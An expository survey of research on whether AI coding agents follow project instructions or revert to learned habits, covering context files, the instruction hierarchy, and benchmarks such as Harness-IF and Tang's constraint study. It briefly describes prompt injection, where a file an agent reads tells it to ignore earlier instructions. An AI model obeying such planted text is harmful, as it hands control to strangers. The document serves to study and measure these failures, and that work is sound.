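# How strongly learned habits override project instructions in AI agents

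## How agents receive project instructions, and what a default is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands and change things on a computer. Most of the research on this subject is about agents that write code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, work inside a programmer's project. The programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests.

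An AI agent has habits, such as which libraries it picks, how it names variables, and when it stops to report back. Projects have their own conventions, which maintainers write down for the agent or leave visible in the code. When a habit conflicts with a convention, the agent can follow only one, and researchers have begun to measure which one it follows.

### What training leaves behind

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it code. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, as distinct from information supplied in a prompt. A model fresh from pretraining can continue any text, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

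Later training does that, through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good replies and make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the grader can be an ordinary computer program, which leaves the model less room to earn a score without solving the problem.

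Any of these stages can leave a habit. For example, Python programs commonly report what they are doing with either the `print` function, which writes a line to the screen, or the `logging` library, which adds severity levels and a choice of where the messages go. A model might favour logging because it is common in public code, because the people who wrote the example replies preferred it, or because a grader gave higher marks to code that used it.

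### One task from start to finish

The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools and files and runs the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness does this.

Suppose a team maintains a Python program that tracks warehouse stock. (This example is adapted from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu, 2026.) The project contains a context file, a text file that the harness loads as instructions at the start of each session. Codex CLI looks for AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. One line in the team's file reads "Report warnings and status messages with print()." A programmer opens Codex and asks for a function that moves stock from one location to another.

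That request reaches the model after a good deal of other text. The prompt begins with a system message from OpenAI's server, descriptions of the available tools, and general instructions that ship with Codex for the model in use. The harness then adds a message about permissions, covering which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command. Any extra instructions from the user's settings come next, followed by the text of AGENTS.md. Codex may gather that text from several places, and it puts the more specific instructions later. A short note giving the working folder comes just before the programmer's request.

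The model's first response will probably be a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as display the file `inventory.py`. The harness carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. The model now sees for the first time that the existing code reports its status through logging, with the line `logger.info("received %d of %s at %s", ...)`. The code does this regardless of the instructions in the context file. The cycle of call and result repeats until the model writes an ordinary message saying that the function is in place.

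One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and their text has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, in a single call to the model. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter version.

Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files in the working folder and the folders above it, joins them, and puts them in a user message just after the system prompt. Xu and Wu document that it introduces them with a preamble that includes the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior", whereas Codex wraps its file in a plain INSTRUCTIONS tag. But Anthropic tells users in *How Claude remembers your project* that Claude treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and that nobody can guarantee strict compliance. If an action must never happen, Anthropic recommends using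 a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

The context file is one of several places where an agent can receive a rule. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six, which it calls instruction surfaces.

| Instruction surface | Who writes it | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Harness default | The agent's maker | At the start of every run; users usually cannot edit it |
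| System prompt | The developer who sets up the agent | At the start |
| Tool description | The tool's author | With the list of tools |
| Skill description | The author of a skill, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job | In Claude Code, the full skill loads when someone invokes it or the model judges it relevant |
| Context file | The project's maintainers | At the start; in Claude Code, files in subfolders load when the agent reads something there |
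| User message | The person giving the task | With each request |

The list omits existing code because the agent receives it as tool output. Existing code can still show a convention without stating it, and such a convention is a precedent. The warehouse project has a precedent for logging and a written rule for print.

### Which text outranks which

Developers train models to prioritize some of these sources over others, following a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024 with three tiers: system messages first, then user messages, then text returned by tools. OpenAI later added a developer tier between system and user. For example, if the system message contains a PIN and an order to keep it secret, and the user asks for the PIN, the model should refuse.

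Guo and colleagues define the policy formally. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the tiers from highest to lowest. Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at tier i. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, the policy keeps only the overlap, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. Otherwise, it ignores tier i, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. A lower tier can therefore narrow what the higher tiers allow but cannot override them.

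The purpose is security, because an agent reads web pages and files that strangers may have written, and one of them could contain an order to ignore earlier instructions. This attack is known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, goes further than the formula by giving tool output and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If two messages of equal rank conflict, the model should follow the later one. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version includes an updated chain of command for conflicting instructions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates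 Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

A message gets its rank from its role label, and developers fix the set of labels in training, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. There is no label for "project rule". Both Codex and Claude Code send the context file under the user label, which gives it the same rank as the programmer's request. In the warehouse project, the print rule therefore counts as an instruction, while the logging calls in `inventory.py` count as information. Xu and Wu use this difference to explain why agents in their experiments mostly followed the file rather than the code.

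A habit from training isn't a message from anyone, so it has no label or rank. The Model Spec does write down some defaults as guidelines, but it ranks them below every developer or user instruction, and even a hint in the conversation can override them. In principle, then, a project's rule should always override a model's habit, but in practice models sometimes follow the habit instead.

### What projects write in their context files

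For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 context files for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public GitHub repositories with at least five stars. The median file was 485 words long for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex. The study describes the files as generally long and difficult to read.

The researchers labelled the contents of a random sample of 332 files by hand, allowing several labels per file. Testing was the most common topic (75.9 percent), followed by implementation details such as code style (70.8 percent), architecture (68.1 percent), development process (65.1 percent) and the commands for building and running the program (63.0 percent). General descriptions of the system appeared in 59.0 percent of the sample, security instructions in 14.8 percent and performance instructions in 14.5 percent.

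Much of this content doesn't conflict with any habit. One file in the collection gives the command `yarn test:core` and adds that it takes about two seconds, which is information a model could not have had without being told. Conflicts are more likely over instructions about style and process, such as using only ASCII characters, writing constants in capitals, or phrasing commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change) in the imperative. Anthropic advises users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves repeating a correction from the last session. A team that follows this advice will fill its file with rules that go against what the agent does by default.

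The files also grow. Among 100 later edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues inspected, 66 added instructions and 19 removed some. Between 59 and 67 percent of the files, depending on the product, had changed more than once. By contrast, Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of such files never changed after the day someone saved them. Public projects that already attract AI contributions may maintain their files better. In either setting, a file may no longer match the code, whether or not people keep adding to it.

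### Defaults, priors and rules that oppose them

A default is what an agent does when no instruction or example bears on the choice. To identify defaults, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, removed all code that could serve as an example from a small web application, then asked for a new feature many times in fresh sessions. They called an option the agent's default if it appeared in more than half of the sessions. One choice was whether to return a record's ID as a number, `1`, or as text, `"1"`, both of which the tests accepted. All four models tested returned numbers by default, though the application's data model still stored IDs as integers, which may have influenced the choice.

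In the warehouse project, for example, an agent that writes logging may be acting on habit or copying `inventory.py`, and the finished code looks the same either way.

A prior is the tendency from training that produces a default. Suppose the model in the example uses logging in most sessions when nothing tells it otherwise. (Xu and Wu did not measure what their models prefer; they tested each convention in both directions so that a preference would favour neither side.) The line asking for print is then an against-prior rule, a rule that asks for something other than the agent's default. For a model that usually uses print, the same line would match the default. Whether a rule is against-prior therefore depends on the model as well as the wording.

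An agent that ignores the instruction and writes logging breaks the rule by doing what it would have done without it, which is called a reversion. An agent that forgets to report any status also breaks the rule, but habit may not be the reason. Counting both failures together makes learned habits look stronger than they are.

The term "pretraining prior" is often best read as shorthand for any learned default, because writers who use it usually have no evidence that the behaviour comes from pretraining. Experiments on a finished agent show only how it behaves. The same preference for logging could come from pretraining, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and the resulting code would look the same. It could even come from the maker's own prompt, which stays in place when a researcher removes the project's rule. To tell the training stages apart, researchers would need copies of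 the model saved before and after each one, which the companies behind the leading commercial agents do not publish. Huang and colleagues state explicitly that their labels describe behaviour, not where in training it arose.

### Knowing a rule, following it, and doing it anyway

An agent that uses logging in a project whose maintainers asked for print may never have received the rule. As of mid-2026, Claude Code read AGENTS.md only if a CLAUDE.md file imported or linked to it, so rules that a team wrote only in AGENTS.md could have no effect. A rule in a subfolder's file enters the prompt only after the agent reads something in that subfolder. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the main project file from disk, but an instruction given only in conversation can disappear. Anthropic therefore tells users whose agent isn't following instructions to check first which files the session has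 loaded.

An agent can receive a rule, and even comment on it, without following it. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code pointed out a conflict between the context file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex did so in only 2 of 80. Both agents followed the file in most of their choices, so whether an agent mentions a conflict is a poor guide to whether its code will follow the file.

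An agent may also comply with a rule when it would have done the same thing without one. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues counted violations in AI-written code in two repositories before and after maintainers added a rule requiring four-space indentation. Violations fell from 60.8 percent of eligible lines to 11.0 percent in the repository using Claude Code, and from 20.2 percent to 7.6 percent in the one using Copilot. Two cases cannot prove that the rule caused the change, and the Claude Code repository has only 342 lines from the earlier period. But in the Copilot repository, about four in five lines were already correct before the rule was added, so the 92 percent compliance afterwards includes lines that would have been correct without it.

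## Measuring whether an agent obeyed a rule or would have done the same anyway

Comparing agents by compliance rate alone can be misleading. In the indentation example from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, the Copilot repository finished with a slightly lower share of wrong lines than the Claude Code repository, but it had started with a much lower share. Relative to its starting share, each repository improved, by about 62 percent with Copilot and about 82 percent with Claude Code, so Claude Code ranks higher on this measure.

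Let c be the compliance rate with the rule in place, and b the rate at which the agent does the same thing without the rule. The rule's effect is c − b, and the share of would-be violations it prevented is (c − b)/(1 − b). If c is 95 percent and b is 94 percent, the rule raised compliance by only one percentage point. A rule with c at 60 percent and b at zero had a much larger effect, 60 points, despite its lower compliance rate. Measuring b requires running the same task without the rule, which researchers seldom do. Huang and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks and found that eight had no control for unprompted behaviour and two had a partial one.

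Compliance rates can also count a rule as obeyed when it never applied. If a task touches no database, a script that searches for violations of a rule about database migrations will find none and record a pass. Many rules also leave no evidence in the finished code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) started from 14,902 candidate instructions in context files, and only 2,053 (13.8 percent) led to an observation that an outsider could check. For example, "Run the linter before committing" is a clear instruction, but the saved change looks the same whether or not the agent ran it.

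An early attempt to separate obedience from habit used unusual instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 instructions, in Chinese and English, that contradict conventions models learn in training, such as the usual format of an answer. They fall into eight types, each matched to the training practice it contradicts. Some of the 15 models tested ranked lower here than on IFEval, a standard test with conventional instructions. The weakness of this approach is that the researchers inferred the conventions from how developers usually train models, instead of first recording what each model did without the instruction.

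### How Harness-IF works

Harness-IF, published in August 2026 by a team led from ByteDance, includes that step for at least some of its rules. Huang and colleagues first read context files, contributor guides, skill descriptions and tool definitions in public GitHub projects, and broke them down into single rules, each narrow enough to be judged pass or fail. Where the collection was thin, they used a language model to propose more rules and reviewed the proposals themselves. The resulting library has 642 rules in seven families: professional writing, output control, code style, workflow, quantitative limits, conditional logic and tool use.

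The researchers then built 60 test items. An item consists of a set of working files, a series of user requests (to fix a bug in a web service, for example, or edit a data-processing script) and a pack of 25 to 35 rules. They spread the rules over the five instruction surfaces that developers and users can edit, choosing at random among the places where a rule could plausibly appear. A rule about naming branches might go in the context file or the system prompt but never in a tool description. (A separate pilot, E0, examined which surface prevails when two of them conflict.)

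The 60 items include 302 of the library's rules, and 256 of those received at least one verdict. The coding test doesn't use the professional-writing rules. The team started with 80 items and chose which to keep partly by how well they separated the models, so the published differences between models may be larger than a random set of tasks would show.

Twelve models attempted every item three times, for a total of 2,160 runs. In each run, every applicable rule got its own verdict. Only 10 to 27 of the rules in a pack had an opportunity to apply, and the researchers left out the rest. They also avoided counting one mistake many times. If an agent never creates a required file, every rule about that file's contents would fail too, so they kept one failure and marked the others as having no opportunity. After these exclusions and the removal of 168 partial passes, 37,616 verdicts remained,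 of which 29,176 were passes and 8,440 were failures.

### Deciding what the default is

To learn what agents do by default, the researchers ran the tasks on nine models without the target rule. If at least five models behaved the same way relative to the rule, the researchers labeled the rule as aligned with the default, against it, or neutral. They could label 287 of the 642 rules this way. Of these, 170 went against the default, 106 aligned with it and 11 were neutral.

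The final library has 282 against-prior rules, 115 aligned rules and 245 neutral ones. Most of these labels did not come from the experiment; 331 match an earlier judgement by the library's curators, and the origin of another 36 can no longer be established. Of the 19,449 verdicts on against-prior rules, 44.1 percent are on rules labelled from observed behaviour, 46.5 percent on rules labelled by curation and 9.4 percent on rules whose labels are of unknown origin.

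Even an observed label is fairly coarse. It records what most of nine models did, so a rule can be labeled against-prior even if four of the probe builds, or one of the twelve models under test, would have followed it without being told. Some passes on against-prior rules are therefore still coincidences. The label also replaces the baseline rate b with a category, so it cannot be used to calculate how much difference a particular rule made.

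The measurement may also be circular, because five of the twelve tested models were also probe builds and helped define the defaults used to score them. To check whether this mattered, Huang and colleagues compared the average gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on against-prior rules. It was 6.06 points for those five models and 5.63 for the seven that had contributed no labels, a difference too small to mean much with twelve models. However, three of the seven were newer versions of a probe build and probably share many of its habits.

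### Accuracy and against-prior accuracy

The benchmark's two main scores use the same verdicts. For agent a, item i and rule r, let z(a,i,r) be 1 if the agent followed the rule and 0 if it did not. Let E(a) be all of that agent's pass-or-fail verdicts, and E_P(a) the ones among them whose rule is against-prior. Then:

Acc(a) = sum of z(a,i,r) over E(a) ÷ number of verdicts in E(a)

AP-Acc(a) = sum of z(a,i,r) over E_P(a) ÷ number of verdicts in E_P(a)

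Acc is the ordinary compliance rate. AP-Acc, short for against-prior accuracy, is the same rate for against-prior rules alone.

| Model | Acc (%) | AP-Acc (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7 | 71.7 | 5.1 |
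| Hy3 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1 | 70.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6 | 67.7 | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

Accuracy across the twelve models ranges from 72.1 to 85.9 percent on all rules and from 66.1 to 78.6 percent on against-prior rules (AP-Acc). Every model does worse on the against-prior rules, by 5.81 points on average. The gap varies enough between models to change some rankings. For example, GPT-5.5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall but loses to it on the against-prior rules. All twelve models predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are probably out of date, though the pattern may still hold.

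The 5.81-point gap understates the difference between against-prior rules and the rest, because overall accuracy includes the against-prior rules. Suppose an agent faces 20 rules, ten of them against-prior, and follows seven of those ten and nine of the other ten. Its accuracy is 80 percent and its AP-Acc is 70 percent, a gap of 10 points. But it followed 90 percent of the other rules, so it did 20 points worse on the against-prior ones.

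The same correction applies to the real figures. Let w be the share of verdicts on against-prior rules and Other the accuracy on all remaining rules. Then

Acc = w × AP-Acc + (1 − w) × Other,

and therefore

Other − AP-Acc = (Acc − AP-Acc) ÷ (1 − w).

In Harness-IF, w is 19,449 ÷ 37,616, or 0.517, so the difference is 5.81 ÷ 0.483, about 12 points. The paper does not report this figure, which is approximate because it applies one pooled value of w to all twelve models. Compliance was about 72 percent on against-prior rules and 84 percent on the rest. The rest includes neutral rules as well as aligned ones, so a comparison with aligned rules alone might give a different result.

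An ordinary program produced 5,013 of the verdicts, for instance by searching the text for a pattern or running a command. On these, the gap between accuracy and AP-Acc is 13.09 points, more than twice the overall gap. But only 977 of them concern against-prior rules, so accuracy is close to the score on the other rules. The gap between the other rules and the against-prior rules is therefore about 16 points (13.09 ÷ 0.805). The corresponding overall gap is 12 points, so much of the apparent doubling comes from the mix of rules.

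The gap between accuracy and AP-Acc stayed positive for all twelve models when Huang and colleagues kept only the cases in which every model had a clean pass or fail on the same rule, item and round. The 95 percent intervals all excluded zero, with lower ends between 1.06 and 4.83 points, but the analysis could not separate any model from its neighbour in the ranking. For rules with observed labels, the mean gap was 11.82 points. This may mean that the curated labels make the gap in the main result smaller, although the rules with observed labels could also differ in other ways.

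### Which rules fail

An agent breaks a requirement by leaving something out and a prohibition by doing something forbidden. The researchers grouped minimums with requirements and caps with prohibitions.

| Type of rule | Verdicts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required actions and minimums | 27,306 | 6,507 | 23.8% |
| Forbidden actions and caps | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% |
| Preferences and permissions | 1,867 | 175 | 9.4% |

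Agents violate requirements and prohibitions at nearly the same rate. Requirements account for 77.1 percent of all failures mostly because projects ask for more of them, and the test has more than three for every prohibition. A tool that only looks for forbidden behaviour would therefore miss most of the violations.

The rules agents break least often are preferences, such as one that favours a compact report format. Huang and colleagues suggest that preferences often match what agents already do. Among the families of rules, output control had the lowest pass rate at 70.9 percent, and quantitative limits had the highest at 82.6 percent. In one output-control failure, an agent wrote its final message in the language and formatting of the surrounding files, although a rule specified a different language.

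These categories don't show how many failures were reversions to habit. Two agents in the test wrote an extra documentation file that a rule expressly forbade, which looks like habit overriding the rule, since the task invited an explanation. An agent that omits a required summary is harder to classify, because it may normally omit summaries or it may have lost track of one rule among thirty. AP-Acc counts both cases as failures without distinguishing them.

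The team also tried the method on 40 cases outside programming, in customer support, legal compliance, marketing, financial analysis and academic writing. Average pass rates ranged from 65.8 to 84.8 percent, with GPT-5.5 first and Claude Opus 4.7 third. Agents therefore break rules in office work too, and the best coding agent is not necessarily the most compliant one elsewhere. The researchers did not calculate AP-Acc for these cases, so the results provide no evidence about habits there.

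### How much the verdicts depend on the judge

For most rules, no simple program can decide whether the agent complied. A language model, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8 percent of the verdicts. It read the record of the run and voted three times, and the majority decided. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200 verdicts. In 84 cases, at least one judge gave no usable verdict. The two models agreed on 62.1 percent of the remaining 116.

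That level of agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two judges who both pass most rules will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here κ was 0.163, which implies that the judges would have agreed in about 55 percent of cases by chance alone. Pass rates for individual models fell by as much as 40 points and rose by as much as 33, though each of those changes is based on a handful of verdicts.

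An earlier comparison with human labels found better agreement, at 69.0 percent (κ = 0.515) over 919 verdicts. It used a related setup with five votes rather than three, and the researchers no longer have the raw labels.

Model judges can do better than this when the criteria are clear. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, then had people label 843 pairs of a coding-agent run and a single criterion. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true passes and the share of true failures that a judge identifies. Guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 89.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85.0, close to the human annotators' 90.5. If two judges were each right 87 percent of the time and erred independently, they would agree on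 about 77 percent of verdicts. The judges in Harness-IF agreed much less often than that, so its rules may be more open to interpretation, or the sample may have been unusually hard.

Peng and colleagues also found that good judges make different mistakes. The top three judges' errors on coding runs overlapped by only 20.6 percent. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, for example by treating an optional step as compulsory, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more likely to overlook a missing step in a long run. Taking several votes from one model, as Harness-IF does with three, reduces the model's random errors but not its consistent ones.

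Whether this undermines the 12-point gap depends on the kind of error. A judge that errs at random, equally often on every kind of rule, would make the gap look smaller than it is, because the errors push both pass rates towards the middle. A judge that was harsher on against-prior rules could create a gap where none existed. Huang and colleagues have no second set of verdicts large enough to test for this. The best evidence against the objection comes from the part of the test that used no judge, where the gap was positive for all twelve models and somewhat larger. The gap therefore looks real, but its exact size in the rest of the panel looks uncertain.

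### Other reasons an against-prior rule might fail

Agents could do worse on against-prior rules for reasons that have little to do with habit. For example, every rule that Harness-IF delivered in the user's message happened to be against-prior, and agents followed these only 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.6 to 83.1 percent on the other four surfaces. The rules themselves may have been difficult, or their placement may have made them harder to follow. Leaving them out would narrow the gap from 12 points to between 10 and 11, by the same rough arithmetic as before.

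Agents may also choose their defaults because they are easy. In the small web application that Zhu and colleagues used, each of the six defaults they found was the most direct way to write the code, and every alternative added a conversion, a wrapper, a naming convention or an extra layer. An agent told to use an alternative has to do slightly more work as well as override a habit, and comparing different rules can't separate the effects of the two.

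One improvement is to keep the task the same and use each model's uninstructed answers as its baseline. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) first had models answer 910 questions with no formatting instructions and recorded which of 66 features, such as bullet lists or headings, each answer contained. A later instruction opposes the baseline if it forbids a feature that was there or requires one that wasn't. A ban on bullet points can therefore oppose one model's habit and match another's.

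The differences were smaller than in Harness-IF. When Qwen3.6-27B received one formatting instruction at a time, it followed 86.8 percent of those that opposed its baseline and 91.3 percent of those that matched it, a difference of 4.5 points. With three instructions at once, the difference was 3.3 points. These figures compare opposed with aligned instructions, so the comparable Harness-IF figure is 12, not 5.81. But they come from one model formatting single answers, and Gao and colleagues established the baseline from only one answer per question, given without a formatting instruction. If a model uses bullet points half the time, one answer doesn't reliably show its habit, and misclassifying instructions as opposed or aligned would shrink the measured difference.

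### Testing a choice in both directions

A stronger design tests the agent with each of two opposite instructions. Suppose an agent uses logging 90 percent of the time and print the rest, whatever the project asks for. It follows the instruction 90 percent of the time when told to use logging and 10 percent when told to use print. Its average compliance rate is 50 percent, as it would be for any agent that ignored the instruction, whatever its preference. An agent that always obeyed would average 100 percent. The average therefore shows how much the instruction controls the outcome, and the difference between the two rates shows how strongly the agent prefers one option.

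Using the same pair of options for both the rule that opposes the habit and the rule that agrees with it solves much of the difficulty problem. The two rules can have the same subject matter, length and placement. Xu and Wu used each of their 16 kinds of convention in both directions for this reason. One option may still be harder to write than the other, but Zhu and colleagues limited the effect of this difference by using hidden tests that accept either version, so the program has to do the same job in both cases.

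*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to three rules per task. Its agents operate simulated applications and robots. Each task has one goal, one starting situation and three versions of an arbitrary rule, such as which letter case to use when rewriting a notification, so a fixed habit can satisfy at most one version. The researchers also ran tasks without giving the agents a rule. On computer tasks, the three models they tested this way succeeded in at most 8.1 percent of runs, when a guess happened to match the rule. Success with a rule is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

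Failure is harder to interpret. On 37 computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 48.6 percent of the time under each of two versions and 75.7 percent under the third, but it completed only 37.8 percent of the tasks under all three. Testing only the third version would have made it look twice as reliable. Before acting, the agent had correctly identified the rule in 97.3 percent of multiple-choice questions, and many of the tasks were long, so it may have failed for reasons unrelated to habit. Liu and colleagues think the differences between versions partly reflect how well each rule agrees with the model's priors, but they did not measure those priors separately.

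The other way to avoid the problem is to ask for something that any agent can do but none does unprompted. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told agents to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`, which never appeared in 1,669 functions written without the instruction. With b at zero, the compliance rate is the effect of the instruction, and the rule is so simple that misunderstanding can't explain a failure. However, the only habit the rule opposes is leaving the comment out, so the test can show whether an instruction is still working, but not whether it would override an established preference for a different library or style.

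## Which tool, library and coding habits survive a contrary instruction

Language models have strong preferences among libraries and programming languages, and models from different companies mostly share them. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 small Python tasks and asked them to use an external library of their choice. Every model's three favourites were NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. No model used more than 39 libraries across all the tasks, although Python has thousands of widely used packages. The models also used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks where the benchmark's own solution did not use it.

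The preference for Python is even stronger. When the researchers left the language open, each model used Python for 90 to 97 percent of the benchmark tasks. They then described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, and had each model write the initial code 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever chose Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. But when the researchers asked for the best languages for these projects, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

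The models weren't told to use anything else, so the experiment identifies their defaults but doesn't test how strongly those defaults resist a contrary instruction. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. In established projects, such defaults may not come up often. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents. Only 1.3 percent added a new dependency, and the agents used a much more diverse set of libraries than earlier studies had found in models working outside a project. This is probably because the maintainers had already made most of the choices. A preference for one web framework has little effect in a project built on another. Such a preference matters more when the agent has to choose for itself, or when a rule forbids the tool it would normally use.

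### Rules that forbid the usual choice

Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, compared ordinary rules with rules that forbid the usual choice. Each of the 12 programming tasks, which covered web interfaces, server programs and Python tools, came with six rules. Four were ordinary, such as a rule setting the programming language. The other two were "counter-intuitive": Tang expected them to oppose the model's usual approach. One Python task, for example, required parsing with regular expressions (text patterns) instead of Python's built-in parser.

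In each run, one model call wrote a design, another wrote the code and a third audited it. Tang tried seven combinations of models and three wordings of the rules on every task, for a total of 252 runs, of which 247 finished. An ordinary program then checked the code against each rule. Compliance was 99.8 percent for the ordinary rules and 90.5 percent for the counter-intuitive ones.

That gap is slightly smaller than the 12 points between against-prior rules and the rest in Harness-IF. Compliance was much higher throughout, perhaps because the agents had six rules to follow instead of about thirty. Tang chose the counter-intuitive rules by judgement and did not run the tasks without those rules, so nobody knows how often the models would have behaved the same way anyway.

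Tang mainly wanted to know whether the wording of a rule affects compliance. The study compared rules written as full sentences, such as "Use CSS Modules for all styling," with short phrases and with tags, such as `NO_TW` for a ban on the styling tool Tailwind. The full sentences took up an average of 428 characters per task and the tags 122. Compliance with the counter-intuitive rules was 90.5 percent with full sentences, 89.5 percent with short phrases and 91.5 percent with tags. For all rules together, the 95 percent interval for the difference in compliance between tags and full sentences stayed within three percentage points of zero.

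In a smaller test, the coding stage received only the design document, without the original rules, and compliance was still within three points of the usual rate. The models seem to have understood the rules in all of these forms and failed for some other reason. But all three wordings had the same content, so the experiment did not test whether it helps to give the reason for a rule or the steps for carrying it out.

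### A few rules account for most of the failures

The 247 runs produced 1,482 checks and 47 failures, and all but one of the failures involved a counter-intuitive rule. Two rules about web styling accounted for 36 of the failures. Agents broke the other counter-intuitive rules at most 10 times in about 450 checks, or roughly 2 percent. The 90.5 percent average is misleading because it combines two rules that agents nearly always broke with many that they nearly always followed.

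Tang then tried eight more bans, all on common Python tools and techniques, with a Claude Opus model. Each ban applied in nine runs.

| Rule | What the agent did | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Use CSS Modules | Wrote styles inside the component | 17 of 21 |
| No inline styles | Wrote inline styles or used Tailwind | 19 of 21 |
| No `urllib`; use a raw socket | Used a socket, but kept `urllib.parse` | 9 of 9 |
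| Seven other Python bans | Followed the rule | 0 of 9 each |

The seven bans that never failed include a ban on the `logging` module in favour of `print`, the same rule as in the warehouse example. The model also stopped using f-strings, the most common way to insert values into text in modern Python, and `pathlib`, a standard module for handling file paths. Nine runs without a failure are weak evidence about any single rule, since a rule that the model breaks 28 percent of the time would still show no failures in nine runs about one time in twenty. But the model followed the seven rules in all 63 checks, so their average failure rate is probably below 5 percent.

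The styling failures seem to come from a strong habit. CSS is the language that sets a web page's appearance. With CSS Modules, the style rules go in a separate file that the component (a piece of the page, such as a to-do list) imports. The agents wrote the styles directly into the component instead.

But the first of these tasks also required the whole answer in a single file, and CSS Modules needs a second one. An agent could have satisfied the checker by importing a style file that it never supplied, but the code would not have run as delivered. Tang attributes 17 failures of the rule to habit and five to this conflict, which adds up to 22 failures in 21 runs, so either at least one count is wrong or the categories overlap. The conflict was present in every run of the task, so it may explain many of the failures that Tang attributes to habit. Tang doesn't report the same conflict in the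 second task, where 19 of 21 runs failed, although that task also had a rule about the output format.

The `urllib` failures have a different pattern. One part of this Python package fetches web pages, and another, `urllib.parse`, splits a web address into pieces such as the site name and the path. In all nine runs, however the ban was worded, the agent obeyed it where it mattered most by writing its own network code with a raw socket, but then imported `urllib.parse` to read the address.

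This may be a habit that survived because the agent didn't connect a small text-handling function with a ban on a networking tool, or it may be a reasonable reading of the rule. Tang points out that banning the whole package is broader than banning its networking part, and a maintainer who wanted to see raw sockets might not care how the program reads an address. Banning `urllib.parse` by name in an experiment could separate these explanations. If the failures disappeared, the scope of the original rule was the problem.

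The failure counts depend on a checker that needed substantial repair. Of the 73 failures it originally reported, 26 were false alarms. The main audit reviewed all 67 failures still listed at that point but only 30 of the passes, so it was much better at finding false alarms than missed violations. The models' own audits were too lenient. When the auditing stage disagreed with the checker, it was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times.

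### When the documentation contradicts what the model learned

Software libraries change their application programming interfaces (APIs), the names and parameters that programs use to call them, after a model's training ends. A function may get a new name, take different parameters or disappear, while what the model learned in training still includes the old version. Researchers can put the current documentation in the prompt and see which version the model uses.

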